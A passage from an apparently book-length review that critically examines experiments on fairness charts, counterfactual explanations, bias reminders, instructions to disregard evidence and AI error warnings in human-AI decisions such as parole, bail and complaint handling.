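People can forget a disclosure made once, so an assistant might instead show the AI's bias next to every recommendation. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this with parole decisions in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Their chart showed the strength and direction of the AI's bias between ethnic groups, and how much each feature contributed. It didn't show what would have changed the recommendation, so it was closer to a bias reminder with figures than to a model counterfactual.

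The participants were 48 Americans without legal expertise, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They read profiles based on real criminal records and decided whether to grant or deny parole. Daish and colleagues matched the same criminal histories to people of each race and sex, so reoffending was equally common in every group. A decision counted as correct if the participant denied parole to someone who had reoffended or granted it to someone who hadn't.

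Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with both recommendations and charts, in varying order. The recommendations and charts were simulated. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, so they contained no useful information. Half the charts showed a strong bias and half showed a weak one.

| | No AI | AI advice | AI advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
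| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Correct denials, as a share of all denials | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gap in accuracy between male and female cases (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap in accuracy between Black and white cases (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance (points, rough calculation) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Overall accuracy stayed the same. The improvement Daish and colleagues report is that denials were correct more often when participants saw the charts. But the lower figures for denials in the other two conditions are hard to reconcile with the accuracy results. Half the people in the profiles had reoffended, so anyone who gets 60% of all decisions right must be right in more than half of their denials. Across all the unassisted decisions, at least 55% of denials must have been correct, not 45%.

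The published figures are averages, and the way they were calculated may explain the discrepancy. An average this low could result from calculating the share separately for small sets of cases, such as the two decisions about white men, and counting it as zero when the participant denied nobody in the set. These zeros would be most common in the unassisted condition, which had the fewest decisions, and least common with the charts. The apparent improvement might then come from the number of decisions.

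The same problem affects the fairness results. For each participant, Daish and colleagues measured the difference in accuracy between two groups, ignoring its direction. An unbiased participant who judges four men and four women could easily get three of the men and two of the women right, a gap of 25 points. Gaps due to chance tend to shrink with more decisions. The last row of the table gives the average gap for someone who is right 60% of the time about both groups, and no condition had a larger gap.

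Daish and colleagues anticipated the objection and found in a simulation that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but the rough calculation suggests otherwise. Despite the paper's title, its results give little reason to think the charts made anyone fairer. A fair comparison would need the same number of decisions in each condition.

The charts also didn't significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated advice. Participants agreed with 58.9% of the recommendations without charts and 56.6% with them (*p* = 0.305). Since the advice was no better than a coin toss, agreement above 50% means it swayed people without helping them. On these figures, a recommendation to deny parole raised the denial rate by about 18 percentage points without charts and 13 with them. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, because the data are consistent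 with anything from a 2-point rise in agreement to a 7-point fall.

Participants found the charts harder to use, and the tool's usability score fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. They correctly identified the size of the AI's bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. Average agreement is a crude measure of whether the charts worked, because a chart that shows little bias gives people no reason to reject the advice. Comparing agreement after strong-bias and weak-bias charts would show whether people used the information.

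## Judges who read counterfactuals about defendants

A model counterfactual describes an AI through an imaginary defendant or customer, whereas a chart of the AI's bias describes the software directly. Readers can mistake the imaginary person for the real one. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) watched eight sitting US state judges make this mistake.

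The judges worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It scores the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest, using their age, the current charge and seven facts about their record. A locally agreed table converts the scores into recommended conditions of release, which the study labelled A (least restrictive) to F (most restrictive). The judges had an average of 16 years on the bench and already used the tool, so only the counterfactuals were new to them.

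### What the judges saw

Yacoby and colleagues built the cases from real records in an Iowa county and gave the defendants invented names and personal details. The judges thought aloud as they read each case and the PSA's recommendation, then made a decision. Next they saw the counterfactuals and could revise their decision.

Facts about the case appeared in blue boxes and the tool's output in red ones. Two of the red boxes held counterfactuals. One listed single changes to the defendant's record that would have made the recommendation less restrictive, and the other listed changes that would have made it more restrictive. If a defendant had missed two court dates and the tool recommended D, the first box might have shown that the recommendation would have been C with only one missed date, and the second that it would have been E with another pending charge.

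If a counterfactual showed that the recommendation depended on an old conviction, a judge might ask what the conviction was for and discount it if the offence was minor. The judge might also trust the tool less if small changes altered its recommendation a lot.

### Misread, then ignored

The judges had completed a tutorial and answered practice questions, but they still mistook the hypothetical changes for facts about the defendant. One looked at a counterfactual with a single missed court date and concluded that "he's only got one failure to appear". Others wanted to know what the pending charge was, although the defendant had none. Showing two boxes added to the confusion, because one made the record better and the other made it worse, and both couldn't be true of the same defendant. One judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?"

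Judges changed their decisions because of these imaginary facts until the researchers corrected their mistake. Yacoby and colleagues' finding that the counterfactuals did not alter decisions refers to decisions after this correction. In a courtroom, nobody would be there to correct the judge, who might detain someone over a conviction that never happened. Yacoby and colleagues warn that this would probably violate the defendant's right to due process.

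Once the judges understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them and saw no reason to decide differently, since the defendant was the same person as before. One judge said that a large jump in the recommendation after one small change would raise doubts about the tool's calculations, which is the kind of use the researchers had hoped for. But the same judge said such a jump would also suggest that the original recommendation wasn't restrictive enough, which treats a weakness of the tool as evidence that the defendant is dangerous.

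After the first four judges, Yacoby and colleagues added a live presentation on what the counterfactuals meant and how a judge might use them. The other four judges could then explain the counterfactuals correctly, but they responded to the actual cases in much the same way as the first four.

### Is legal training to blame?

Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the judges' legal training interfered with how they read the counterfactuals. Law students learn to ask whether a victim would still have been harmed if the defendant had acted more carefully. That question changes the defendant's conduct in the case at hand, whereas the PSA counterfactuals change the defendant's history, which is already fixed by the time of the hearing.

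Their other example of legal reasoning fits this explanation less well. In discrimination cases, courts ask whether a manager would have made the same decision about an employee of a different race or gender. A model counterfactual likewise changes a fact about one person to learn how the model decides. Judges can follow this logic when the manager's conduct is at issue, but in the study they were deciding what to do with a defendant, not evaluating the tool.

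The procedure may also have misled the judges. A judge who is shown a changed record and asked whether they want to reconsider could naturally assume that something about the case has changed, as one judge said.

Ignoring the counterfactuals may have been reasonable. Several judges said they relied mainly on the facts of the case, and one never looked at the recommendations when deciding in court. A judge who gives a recommendation no weight has no reason to change a decision after learning what produced the recommendation. But other judges did sometimes defer to the tool, and people tend to underestimate how much such advice affects them.

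### What eight judges can show

If the eight judges had been chosen at random, the fact that they all made the same mistake would mean that probably between 63% and 100% of all judges would make it (a 95% interval). But the researchers approached some judges directly and found others through referrals, and all eight saw the same style of display. The study is good evidence that experienced professionals can misread a model counterfactual even after instruction, but it is not good evidence of how often this would happen with a better display.

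The study also can't show whether counterfactuals make decisions more accurate. The defendants were synthetic, so nobody could check whether they later missed court or reoffended, and there was no comparison group that reconsidered its decisions without seeing counterfactuals.

In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges chose between release without payment and cash bail for real defendants, with or without a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. The 70% doesn't measure the tool's influence, because judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations anyway.

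The trial didn't include counterfactuals. But if the advice makes no detectable difference to judges' errors, explaining the advice can help only by changing which recommendations judges follow.

### Mistaking the AI's inputs for causes

Lay readers make a related mistake. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI had used nine facts about Tom to predict that he earned less than £30,000. Some were plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree. Others were more likely to be effects, such as renting a penthouse, and a few seemed irrelevant, such as owning an office plant.

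The first experiment divided 93 participants into three groups. One group heard nothing about an AI, another saw an AI's prediction, and the third saw the prediction and a counterfactual for each fact, such as "If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted" a salary of at least £30,000. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with an office plant to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom get one in the hope of a higher salary.

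Participants who saw the counterfactuals recommended these steps more strongly than either of the other groups (*p* < 0.001). Their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction. So the counterfactuals made people more willing to treat an office plant as a way to get a high salary, but they don't seem to have convinced people that plants were a better sign of one.

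The second experiment, with 271 participants, tested a remedy. Half the participants read a notice that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor linked to higher salaries does not necessarily cause them. Those of them who saw counterfactuals also read that the explanations were about correlations. The notice had its own page, and participants saw a reminder of it before the questions.

Among people who saw counterfactuals, the notice significantly lowered the recommendations (*p* = 0.01), to about the level of people who had seen only the AI's prediction. It had no significant effect in the other groups. Each group had only about 45 people, so some of the counterfactuals' effect may have remained without being detected. In this experiment, the prediction alone had also made people recommend the steps more strongly than people who heard nothing about an AI, and the notice didn't significantly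 reduce that effect.

The notice also seems to have lowered recommendations for almost all of the nine facts, probably including at least one of the plausible causes. If so, it made people more sceptical in general, not better at telling causes from correlations. That would still be an improvement when most of the suggested steps are useless, as they were here, but it might do harm when most of them are sound.

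The notice reduced the recommendations to roughly where they would have been without the counterfactuals, and correcting the judges had a similar effect. Both corrections addressed a misunderstanding, but neither study shows that the counterfactuals then helped readers.

### Feeling helped and being helped

People may find a counterfactual helpful without learning much from it. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared counterfactuals with causal explanations of the same decisions. Participants read 16 decisions by an app, each with an explanation, and then judged 16 new cases without the app's help. One version of the app assessed whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving, a familiar subject, and the other used unfamiliar technical measures to assess whether chemicals were safe to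 handle.

A counterfactual explanation might be that Elliot would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach. The matching causal explanation was that he was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. In the first experiment, 177 participants rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, but they predicted the app's decisions equally well with either kind of explanation. They were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% about chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment had no group without explanations, so these figures can't show how much either kind helped.

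In the second experiment, 173 participants decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals made more correct decisions overall (*p* ≈ 0.03). Celar and Byrne take this as a sign that counterfactuals are useful for personal decisions, but the main difference seems to be that these participants were more willing to take the risk. The published intervals suggest they were about 15 percentage points more likely to go ahead when it was safe, and about 8 points more likely when it wasn't. Participants tended to be too cautious, so greater willingness raised their accuracy. But this measure gives equal weight to taking a needless taxi and driving home drunk, and few people would consider those errors equally bad.

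In two more experiments, the app was always wrong, and so were the explanations it gave for its answers. For decisions about their own driving, participants agreed with the faulty app 43% of the time, so they were right 57% of the time, compared with 63% after using the correct app. They mostly relied on what they already knew about alcohol. Counterfactual explanations protected them from the app's errors no better than causal explanations did.

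Counterfactuals can also be more persuasive than causal explanations. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes experiments based on a well-known choice between two responses to an epidemic that threatens 600 people. One saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When an AI proposed the less typical option, a fifth to a quarter of the participants who had chosen the typical one switched. When the AI added that past outcomes would have been worse with the participants' option, a third to nearly half switched. A matching causal explanation had no such effect.

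Both responses save 200 people on average, so switching was no improvement by that standard. An assistant's counterfactual about a complaint could similarly persuade a reviewer, whether or not the assistant was right.

Byrne's account of how people understand counterfactuals also helps explain the judges' confusion. In eye-tracking experiments, people who heard "if there had been roses in the shop then there would have been lilies" looked back and forth between a picture of both flowers and the same picture crossed out. They were keeping two situations in mind and had to remember which one was real. A judge with a full case file and a list of possible changes has far more to keep track of.

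More informative counterfactuals might work better. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Some counterfactuals gave one alternative value for a feature of the house, and others gave a range. Only people who saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than people who saw no explanation. But the evidence that ranges are better is weak, because the improvement with single values was close to significant (*p* = 0.079) and the kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from each other. None of the explanations helped people predict the AI's output for a new house.

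People who saw ranges also chose to rely on the AI more often. That was sensible in this study, because people tended to make larger errors on their own, but the researchers didn't test whether people who saw ranges would also rely more on a bad AI.

### Explanations of risk scores

In *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) tested AI explanations on cases where the defendant's later behaviour was known. They recruited 559 people online, who each rated how likely 30 real defendants were to commit another crime before trial, on a scale from 0 to 10. One group worked without an AI, another saw an AI's risk score, and four groups saw the score with an explanation.

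Two of these groups saw three counterfactual versions of each defendant, with facts changed so that a high-risk score would become a lower one, or the reverse. The "diverse" versions could change any of the six facts the AI used, while the "selective" ones could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge. Of the other two groups, one saw a list of the facts that had raised or lowered the score, and the other saw only the most influential fact in each direction.

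Ibrahim and colleagues scored each rating as 1 − (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the predicted probability of a new crime and *o* is 1 if the person reoffended and 0 if not. They then calculated how much of the gap between unaided people and the AI each group had closed:

**gain = (group's score − unaided score) ÷ (AI's score − unaided score)**

| What participants saw | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
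| AI's risk score only | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Score and full list of influential facts | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Score and most influential facts | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

The AI alone scored 0.80, and the published gains imply that unaided people scored about 0.71. Every group that had the AI's help did better than unaided people, but none of the explanations significantly improved on showing the AI's score without one. Answering 5 for every defendant would have scored 0.75, about as well as most of the groups with the AI's help.

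When the AI had misclassified a defendant, people who saw the diverse counterfactuals made significantly better predictions than people who saw only the score. They were also the only group whose opinion of the AI's accuracy matched how accurate it had been for them. Since their predictions were no better overall, they probably did slightly worse on the defendants the AI had classified correctly. Similarly, in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, people who saw explanations that highlighted gendered words overrode both bad and good advice more often.

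Participants' comments suggest how counterfactuals can expose errors. One noticed that the AI would have given a lower risk score to a defendant with more juvenile charges, which makes little sense. Another lowered the rating when a defendant was close to the age at which the AI would have given a lower score, a sensible way to treat a borderline case. But others found the imaginary defendants too different from the real one, or complained that the counterfactuals didn't explain why the AI had given its actual score.

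### Telling readers what an explanation leaves out

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without AI training about an applicant for a higher credit limit. The AI had given the applicant a score of 31, and a counterfactual showed the smallest changes that would have raised it to 50. Seven of the nine assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important reasons for the current score, which a counterfactual does not show.

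Changing one factor may reverse a decision even if other factors influenced it more. A low credit score might be due mainly to years of missed payments, while the smallest change that raises it enough might be to pay off one loan. Likewise, if an assistant accepted a complaint but would have rejected it without its threat, the threat changed the outcome, but the evidence may still have influenced the decision more.

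Showing the interviewees other explanations that did answer the question, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, didn't reliably correct them. Some thought the additional explanation confirmed their mistaken reading.

Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out when an explanation doesn't contain the answer to the user's question, and tested it on 316 people. Instead of counterfactuals, they used two other kinds of explanation, one of which was a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the applicant's score. After practising, participants answered ten questions without the chatbot. Four could be answered from the chart, and for the other six the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The middle column of the table is calculated from the other two.

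| Practice with the chart | Correct when the chart had the answer | Correct when it didn't | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description only | 67.6% | 37% | 49.3% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 79.2% | 50% | 61.5% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 73% | 76.0% |

Someone who always answered "cannot tell" would have got 60% of all questions right, so general scepticism could have produced much of the overall gain. But scepticism would have lowered the figures in the first column, and those rose too. Participants became better at telling what the chart could and couldn't show, a clearer improvement than Tešić and Hahn's notice produced.

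The chatbot groups also spent about 50% longer on the study and had to ask at least ten questions, so some of the gain may come from practice. The test measured how well people understood an explanation, not whether it helped them make better decisions.

Even a reader who understands a counterfactual may expect too much of it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that loan applicants read counterfactuals as advice on how to get a loan. The advice may fail if, for example, their other circumstances change while they follow it.

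### When the counterfactual is a text

None of these studies showed readers a rewritten message, but a reviewer could easily misread one in the same way. If the assistant shows the kettle complaint without its threat of court action, the reviewer may think the customer has withdrawn the threat or sent a second, calmer message. A convincing rewrite makes this mistake more likely because it looks like something a customer would send.

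Adding a cue is riskier than removing one. A fair test of paired texts has to add threats to some calm complaints, and a reviewer who mistakes an edited complaint for the original would attribute a threat to a customer who never made one. An assistant used for real decisions should therefore remove cues but not add them, except in training exercises with invented customers.

The judges' later reaction is a problem too. A reviewer who knows that the calm version isn't real might see no reason to consider it, since the actual customer did threaten to sue. The assistant has to make clear that the comparison is a check on the reviewer's own judgment. For example, it could place this notice above the copy:

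> The assistant removed a threat of legal action from this message. The customer did not write this version. Would you make the same decision without the threat?

If reviewers made a provisional decision on the copy before seeing the original, they would also find the copy harder to dismiss, because they would already have used it. The notice would be even more important then, since they would have no original to compare the copy with. The experience with the judges suggests that one explanation at the start of a shift wouldn't be enough, so the notice should appear on every copy, including any that the organisation keeps in the customer's file.

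## Reminders and warnings about bias

The notice above a counterfactual text is a prompt for reviewers to check their judgment against that text. A bias reminder on its own takes less work to prepare, because nobody has to rewrite the complaint, but without a second version to compare, reviewers have to work out for themselves whether the bias has affected them and how much to correct for it.

A message can remind readers of their own bias ("threats of legal action tend to sway reviewers") or warn them about the AI's ("this assistant tends to favour complaints that contain threats"). The warning ought to be easier to heed, because readers then have to distrust someone else's advice rather than a judgment that already feels like their own. Developers can also put reminders in an AI judge's prompt, but the ones discussed here are for people.

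### A settlement demand the judges had to ignore

Courts use something similar when jurors hear evidence that the law excludes, such as a confession the police obtained illegally. Sklansky (2015) explains that an "instruction to disregard" tells jurors to ignore particular evidence they have already heard. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested whether judges themselves can ignore such evidence.

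In one scenario, 175 US judges decided how much to award a teacher who had lost his right arm after a delivery truck hit him. The company admitted fault and disputed only the amount. Settlement talks led by the judge just before the trial had failed. Some judges read that the teacher had demanded $175,000 in those talks, others read $10 million, and the rest saw no figure. The materials included a reminder that settlement discussions "are, of course, not admissible evidence at trial".

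| Demand in the talks | Judges | Average award | Median award | Middle half of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 | $366,000 to $1,500,000 |
| $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 to $750,000 |
| None | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 | $325,000 to $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 | $575,000 to $3,000,000 |

The two versions went to different sets of judges, so each demand has its own comparison group. Both demands had a significant effect, but the typical (median) award changed much less than the average. The $10 million demand nearly tripled the average and raised the median by 43%. The $175,000 demand cut the average by more than half and the median by 17%.

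The demand still had a lot of influence, but we can't tell whether the reminder weakened it, because every judge who saw a demand also saw the reminder. The reminder was a rule of evidence, with no mention of anchoring. A judge who wanted to obey it wasn't told how the demand might have shifted the award, or given arguments against the demand like those that helped the experts in Mussweiler and colleagues' study.

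The scenario also had no correct award. Wistrich and colleagues acknowledge that a demand may reveal something about how much harm the plaintiff thinks he has suffered, so giving it some weight needn't make an award less accurate.

Their main remedy is to have one judge lead the settlement talks and another try the case, so that the person who decides doesn't see the number. This is like showing a reviewer only the copy without the cue. They also recommend a schedule of suitable awards, which would give judges a better anchor. A complaints team could similarly show the usual range of payments next to each complaint, which might help even when the team can see the customer's demand.

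### Ignoring evidence that is true

Another scenario shows why courts are a risky model for bias reminders. A consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. Of the judges who knew only the basic facts, 56% (25 of 45) found for him. Other judges also heard about a tape on which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of those who ruled the tape confidential and therefore inadmissible, 29% (7 of 24) found for him, about the same as the 25% (3 of 12) of those who allowed it.

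The judges who excluded the tape and then apparently relied on it made a legal error. But the tape showed that the claim was false, so relying on it made their verdicts more accurate. The law excludes such tapes so that clients can speak freely to their lawyers, even though some verdicts will be wrong as a result. A complaints team has no comparable reason to ignore a threat that is evidence of a valid complaint.

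In two scenarios the judges did seem to ignore what they knew. They convicted a robbery suspect 21% of the time after excluding his confession and 18% when they had never heard of it. Of the judges who knew that a search had found drugs and a murder weapon, 28% thought the police had grounds for it, compared with 24% of those who didn't know. Each comparison had about 100 judges, so it could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points.

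Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision, though they say testing this would take more data. If they are right, reminders may work better on reviewers who expect someone to check their decisions.

### Why a reason works better than a rule

Researchers have often tested whether mock jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, a meta-analysis of 48 studies with 8,474 participants, concludes that the instruction does not eliminate the evidence's influence, but that jurors may comply more if the judge explains why they should ignore it. Some explanations work less well than others, however. According to the passage quoted in *Brain Lessons* (2025), instructions to ignore evidence against the defendant were less effective when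 judges gave no reason or said that the evidence was illegally obtained.

An experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997), which Wistrich and colleagues describe, shows how much the reason can matter. Students read about a murder case with weak evidence, and some also learned of a phone call in which the defendant incriminated himself.

| What students learned about the call | Voted to convict |
|---|---|
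| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge allowed it as evidence | 79% |
| The judge told them to ignore it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge told them to ignore it because the recording was barely audible | 24% |

The students apparently followed the instruction fully only when it gave them a reason to think the evidence was worthless. A recording nobody can make out is worthless as evidence, but a missing warrant doesn't make a confession less believable.

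People may not fully disregard information even when they have a good reason to. In an experiment by Golding and Hauselt (1994), also described by Wistrich and colleagues, students rated how nice a teaching assistant was on a scale from 1 to 10. Those who had heard nothing bad about her rated her 9.33, and those who had heard an unflattering story rated her 6.58. The rating was 6.71 when the storyteller added that she probably shouldn't have mentioned it, and 8.09 when she said she had confused the assistant with someone else. That correction left no reason to think badly of the assistant, but it reversed only about 55% of the drop in her rating, possibly because students had already reinterpreted other things about her in light of the story.

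Telling people to ignore something can also backfire. In an early study of mock juries, the average award to an injured passenger was $33,000 if the driver was uninsured and $37,000 if he was insured. If he was insured and the judge told the jury to ignore it, the average was $46,000. Only 30 juries took part, so the increase could be chance, but some later studies found a similar effect while others did not. One explanation is that people resent being told what they may consider. Another is that they have to keep something in mind to check whether they are ignoring it. In one experiment, students told not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute.

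For the bank complaint, the reminder "Ignore any threat of legal action" gives a rule without a reason. A better reminder might read: "Last year, complaints with a threat of legal action were no more likely to be valid than complaints without one." This gives reviewers a reason to disregard the threat, but the organisation would have to check that it is true. If threats were more common among valid complaints, the organisation should include that in the reminder, with the figures.

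*Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence?* tests four strategies: giving jurors a reason to ignore the evidence, making them suspicious of it, having them commit to ignoring it, and having them advise future jurors.

### The bias blind spot

A reviewer may accept that threats sway reviewers but still think the reminder is meant for colleagues. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, found that people rated themselves as less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves as better than average read what was in effect a bias reminder, a description of how a bias could have affected their ratings. They still insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective.

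Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, gives two main reasons for the bias blind spot besides the wish to think well of oneself. People look inward for signs of bias, although bias tends to work unconsciously. They are also convinced that they see things as they are, so they conclude that anyone who disagrees is biased. A reviewer who asks "Did the threat sway me?" will probably find no sign that it did, even if it did.

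If reviewers first decide using the copy without the threat, the organisation can tell them how often they changed their decision after reading the original. Reviewers might find their own record harder to dismiss than a general warning, because it makes it harder to believe that only other people are biased.

### Knowing how far to correct

Reviewers who accept that they are biased may still not know how to correct for it. According to the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke (1994), people can correct a bias only if they are aware of it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to adjust it. Awareness removed the bias in some of the studies they reviewed and led to too small an adjustment in others, according to the passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010).

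Suppose a reviewer scores the strength of each complaint out of 100 and upholds it at 50 or more, and a threat adds 10 points to the score. An invalid complaint that deserves 45 gets 55 if it includes a threat. A reviewer who knows the size of the effect subtracts 10 and correctly rejects the complaint. A reviewer who knows only that threats sway people might subtract 3 and still uphold it. Another might subtract 25, which is enough to reject the invalid complaint but also lowers the score of a valid, threatening complaint that deserves 60 from 70 to 45, so the reviewer wrongly rejects that one too.

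Some mock jurors overcorrect when told to ignore evidence. Wistrich and colleagues cite studies in which people who heard inadmissible evidence and were told to ignore it treated the party it harmed better than people who had never heard it did. In one of these studies, the jurors who most enjoyed effortful thinking were the most likely to overcorrect. Careful readers may therefore need to know the size of the bias as much as careless ones do.

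The direction of a bias isn't always obvious. Glikson and colleagues' results for anger show that it can differ from one reader to the next, so the same reminder could lead some people to correct in the wrong direction.

Correcting for bias also takes time and attention. Wistrich and colleagues conclude from the wider research that people find it easier to ignore information when they aren't busy with other mental tasks and when the information isn't vivid or emotional. Neither condition holds for a reviewer who has a long queue and is dealing with a furious customer.

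### Warning people about a biased AI

A warning about the AI avoids some of these problems, because people don't have to admit a bias of their own. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments on a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of tissue containing dark and light cells and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. In one version, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark.

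After some practice, participants classified 60 samples with recommendations from an AI and then 25 without them. The AI was right about 50 of the 60 and wrong about the other 10, which all had the same mix of cells, such as 40% dark and 60% light. The AI made none of these errors in the first 10 samples, so that participants wouldn't lose trust in it at the start.

The warnings appeared once, before the first of the 60 samples. In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" and another that "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct". A third group read nothing about the AI's accuracy. In the second experiment, with 198 people, everyone read that AI recommendations can help to reduce human error. Half also read that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations".

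The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that read the general warning but got no help from the AI. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
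| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The general warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment but made little difference in the third while the AI was on. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group without accuracy information, but only in the second half of the AI phase. By then the uninformed group had begun to follow the AI more, while the warned group had stayed cautious.

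Vicente and Matute advise developers to state an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. The first experiment gives only weak support for this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. While the AI was on, they differed by 7 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

### Did the protection last?

People who have worked with a biased AI can keep making its errors after they stop using it. The second column of the table shows these later errors. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warnings reduced them. They point out that in the third experiment, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI's help, while the warned group did not. But this doesn't establish that the warning helped, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly.

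The three experiments together give better evidence, and the warnings' protection probably did last after the AI was gone, at least for the few minutes that the experiments covered. A rough calculation that pools them, counting "20% wrong" as the warning in the first, suggests that the warnings reduced errors by about 12 percentage points after the AI was gone (95% interval 6 to 17), compared with about 11 points while it was on. The reduction while the AI was on ranged from 3 to 16 points across the experiments, but with groups of this size that much variation could be chance.

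The warning's effect did not clearly extend to new cases. After the AI was removed, participants saw samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the first two experiments, warned participants were not significantly less likely than unwarned ones to give these samples the label the AI had wrongly given to others.

On samples where the AI was right, error rates were about the same with and without the warning. So, unlike Tešić and Hahn's notice about correlation and cause, the warning made people more accurate rather than just more sceptical. This is probably because participants could check the AI's advice by looking at the sample. Someone who doubts a prediction about reoffending can't check it this way, and could easily reject good advice along with bad.

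Participants also did well without the AI. In the third experiment, people who never had it judged about 97% of the first 60 samples correctly, compared with about 94% in both groups that did. The AI cut errors from 13% to between 3% and 5% on the mirror image of the mix it got wrong, but this didn't make up for its mistakes. A better warning could at most have limited the harm from using it.

Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to stop participants from following its bad advice. In the first experiment, the group without accuracy information estimated afterwards that 22% of the recommendations had been wrong. This was closer to the true 17% than the other two groups' estimates, yet this group followed the bad advice most often. These participants may have realised how often the AI was wrong only by the end, or noticed errors without seeing that they all involved one kind of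 sample. With a specific warning, such as "this assistant tends to favour complaints that contain threats", reviewers would know where to look, so it might work better than the general warnings tested here.

None of the experiments included an unbiased AI, so they could not measure the harm an unnecessary warning might do. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. An organisation should therefore test its assistant for bias before warning people, and drop the warning once it has fixed the bias.

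### Do disclaimers create overconfidence?

Most AI products carry a standard disclaimer instead of a warning about a known fault. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) argues that such disclaimers can make people trust AI more, because an AI that admits its limits seems honest. In the study, 52 participants, most with a master's degree, gave 378 ratings of short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI.

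Each passage had no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small or bold type at the end, or a banner at the top. The medical disclaimer, for example, read "This is general information, not medical advice." Half the passages contained persuasive cues, including urgency ("don't wait"), authority ("experts recommend") and popularity ("millions of people"). Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the passage, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

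| Disclaimer | Average reported influence |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small type at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold type at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

These differences were not significant. The question may also be unreliable, because participants in the first row reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there.

To show that disclaimers create overconfidence, the study would first have to show that people trusted passages more when they had a disclaimer. Todkar reports trust by subject and by the presence of persuasive cues, but not by the presence of a disclaimer. The average trust of 3.94 is therefore not evidence of how disclaimers affect trust. Trust was lowest for the passages about AI, at 3.84, but it was almost as low for finance.

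High trust is overconfidence only if people trust advice more than its accuracy justifies. The study did not compare accurate passages with inaccurate ones, so a trust rating of 4 could have been reasonable.

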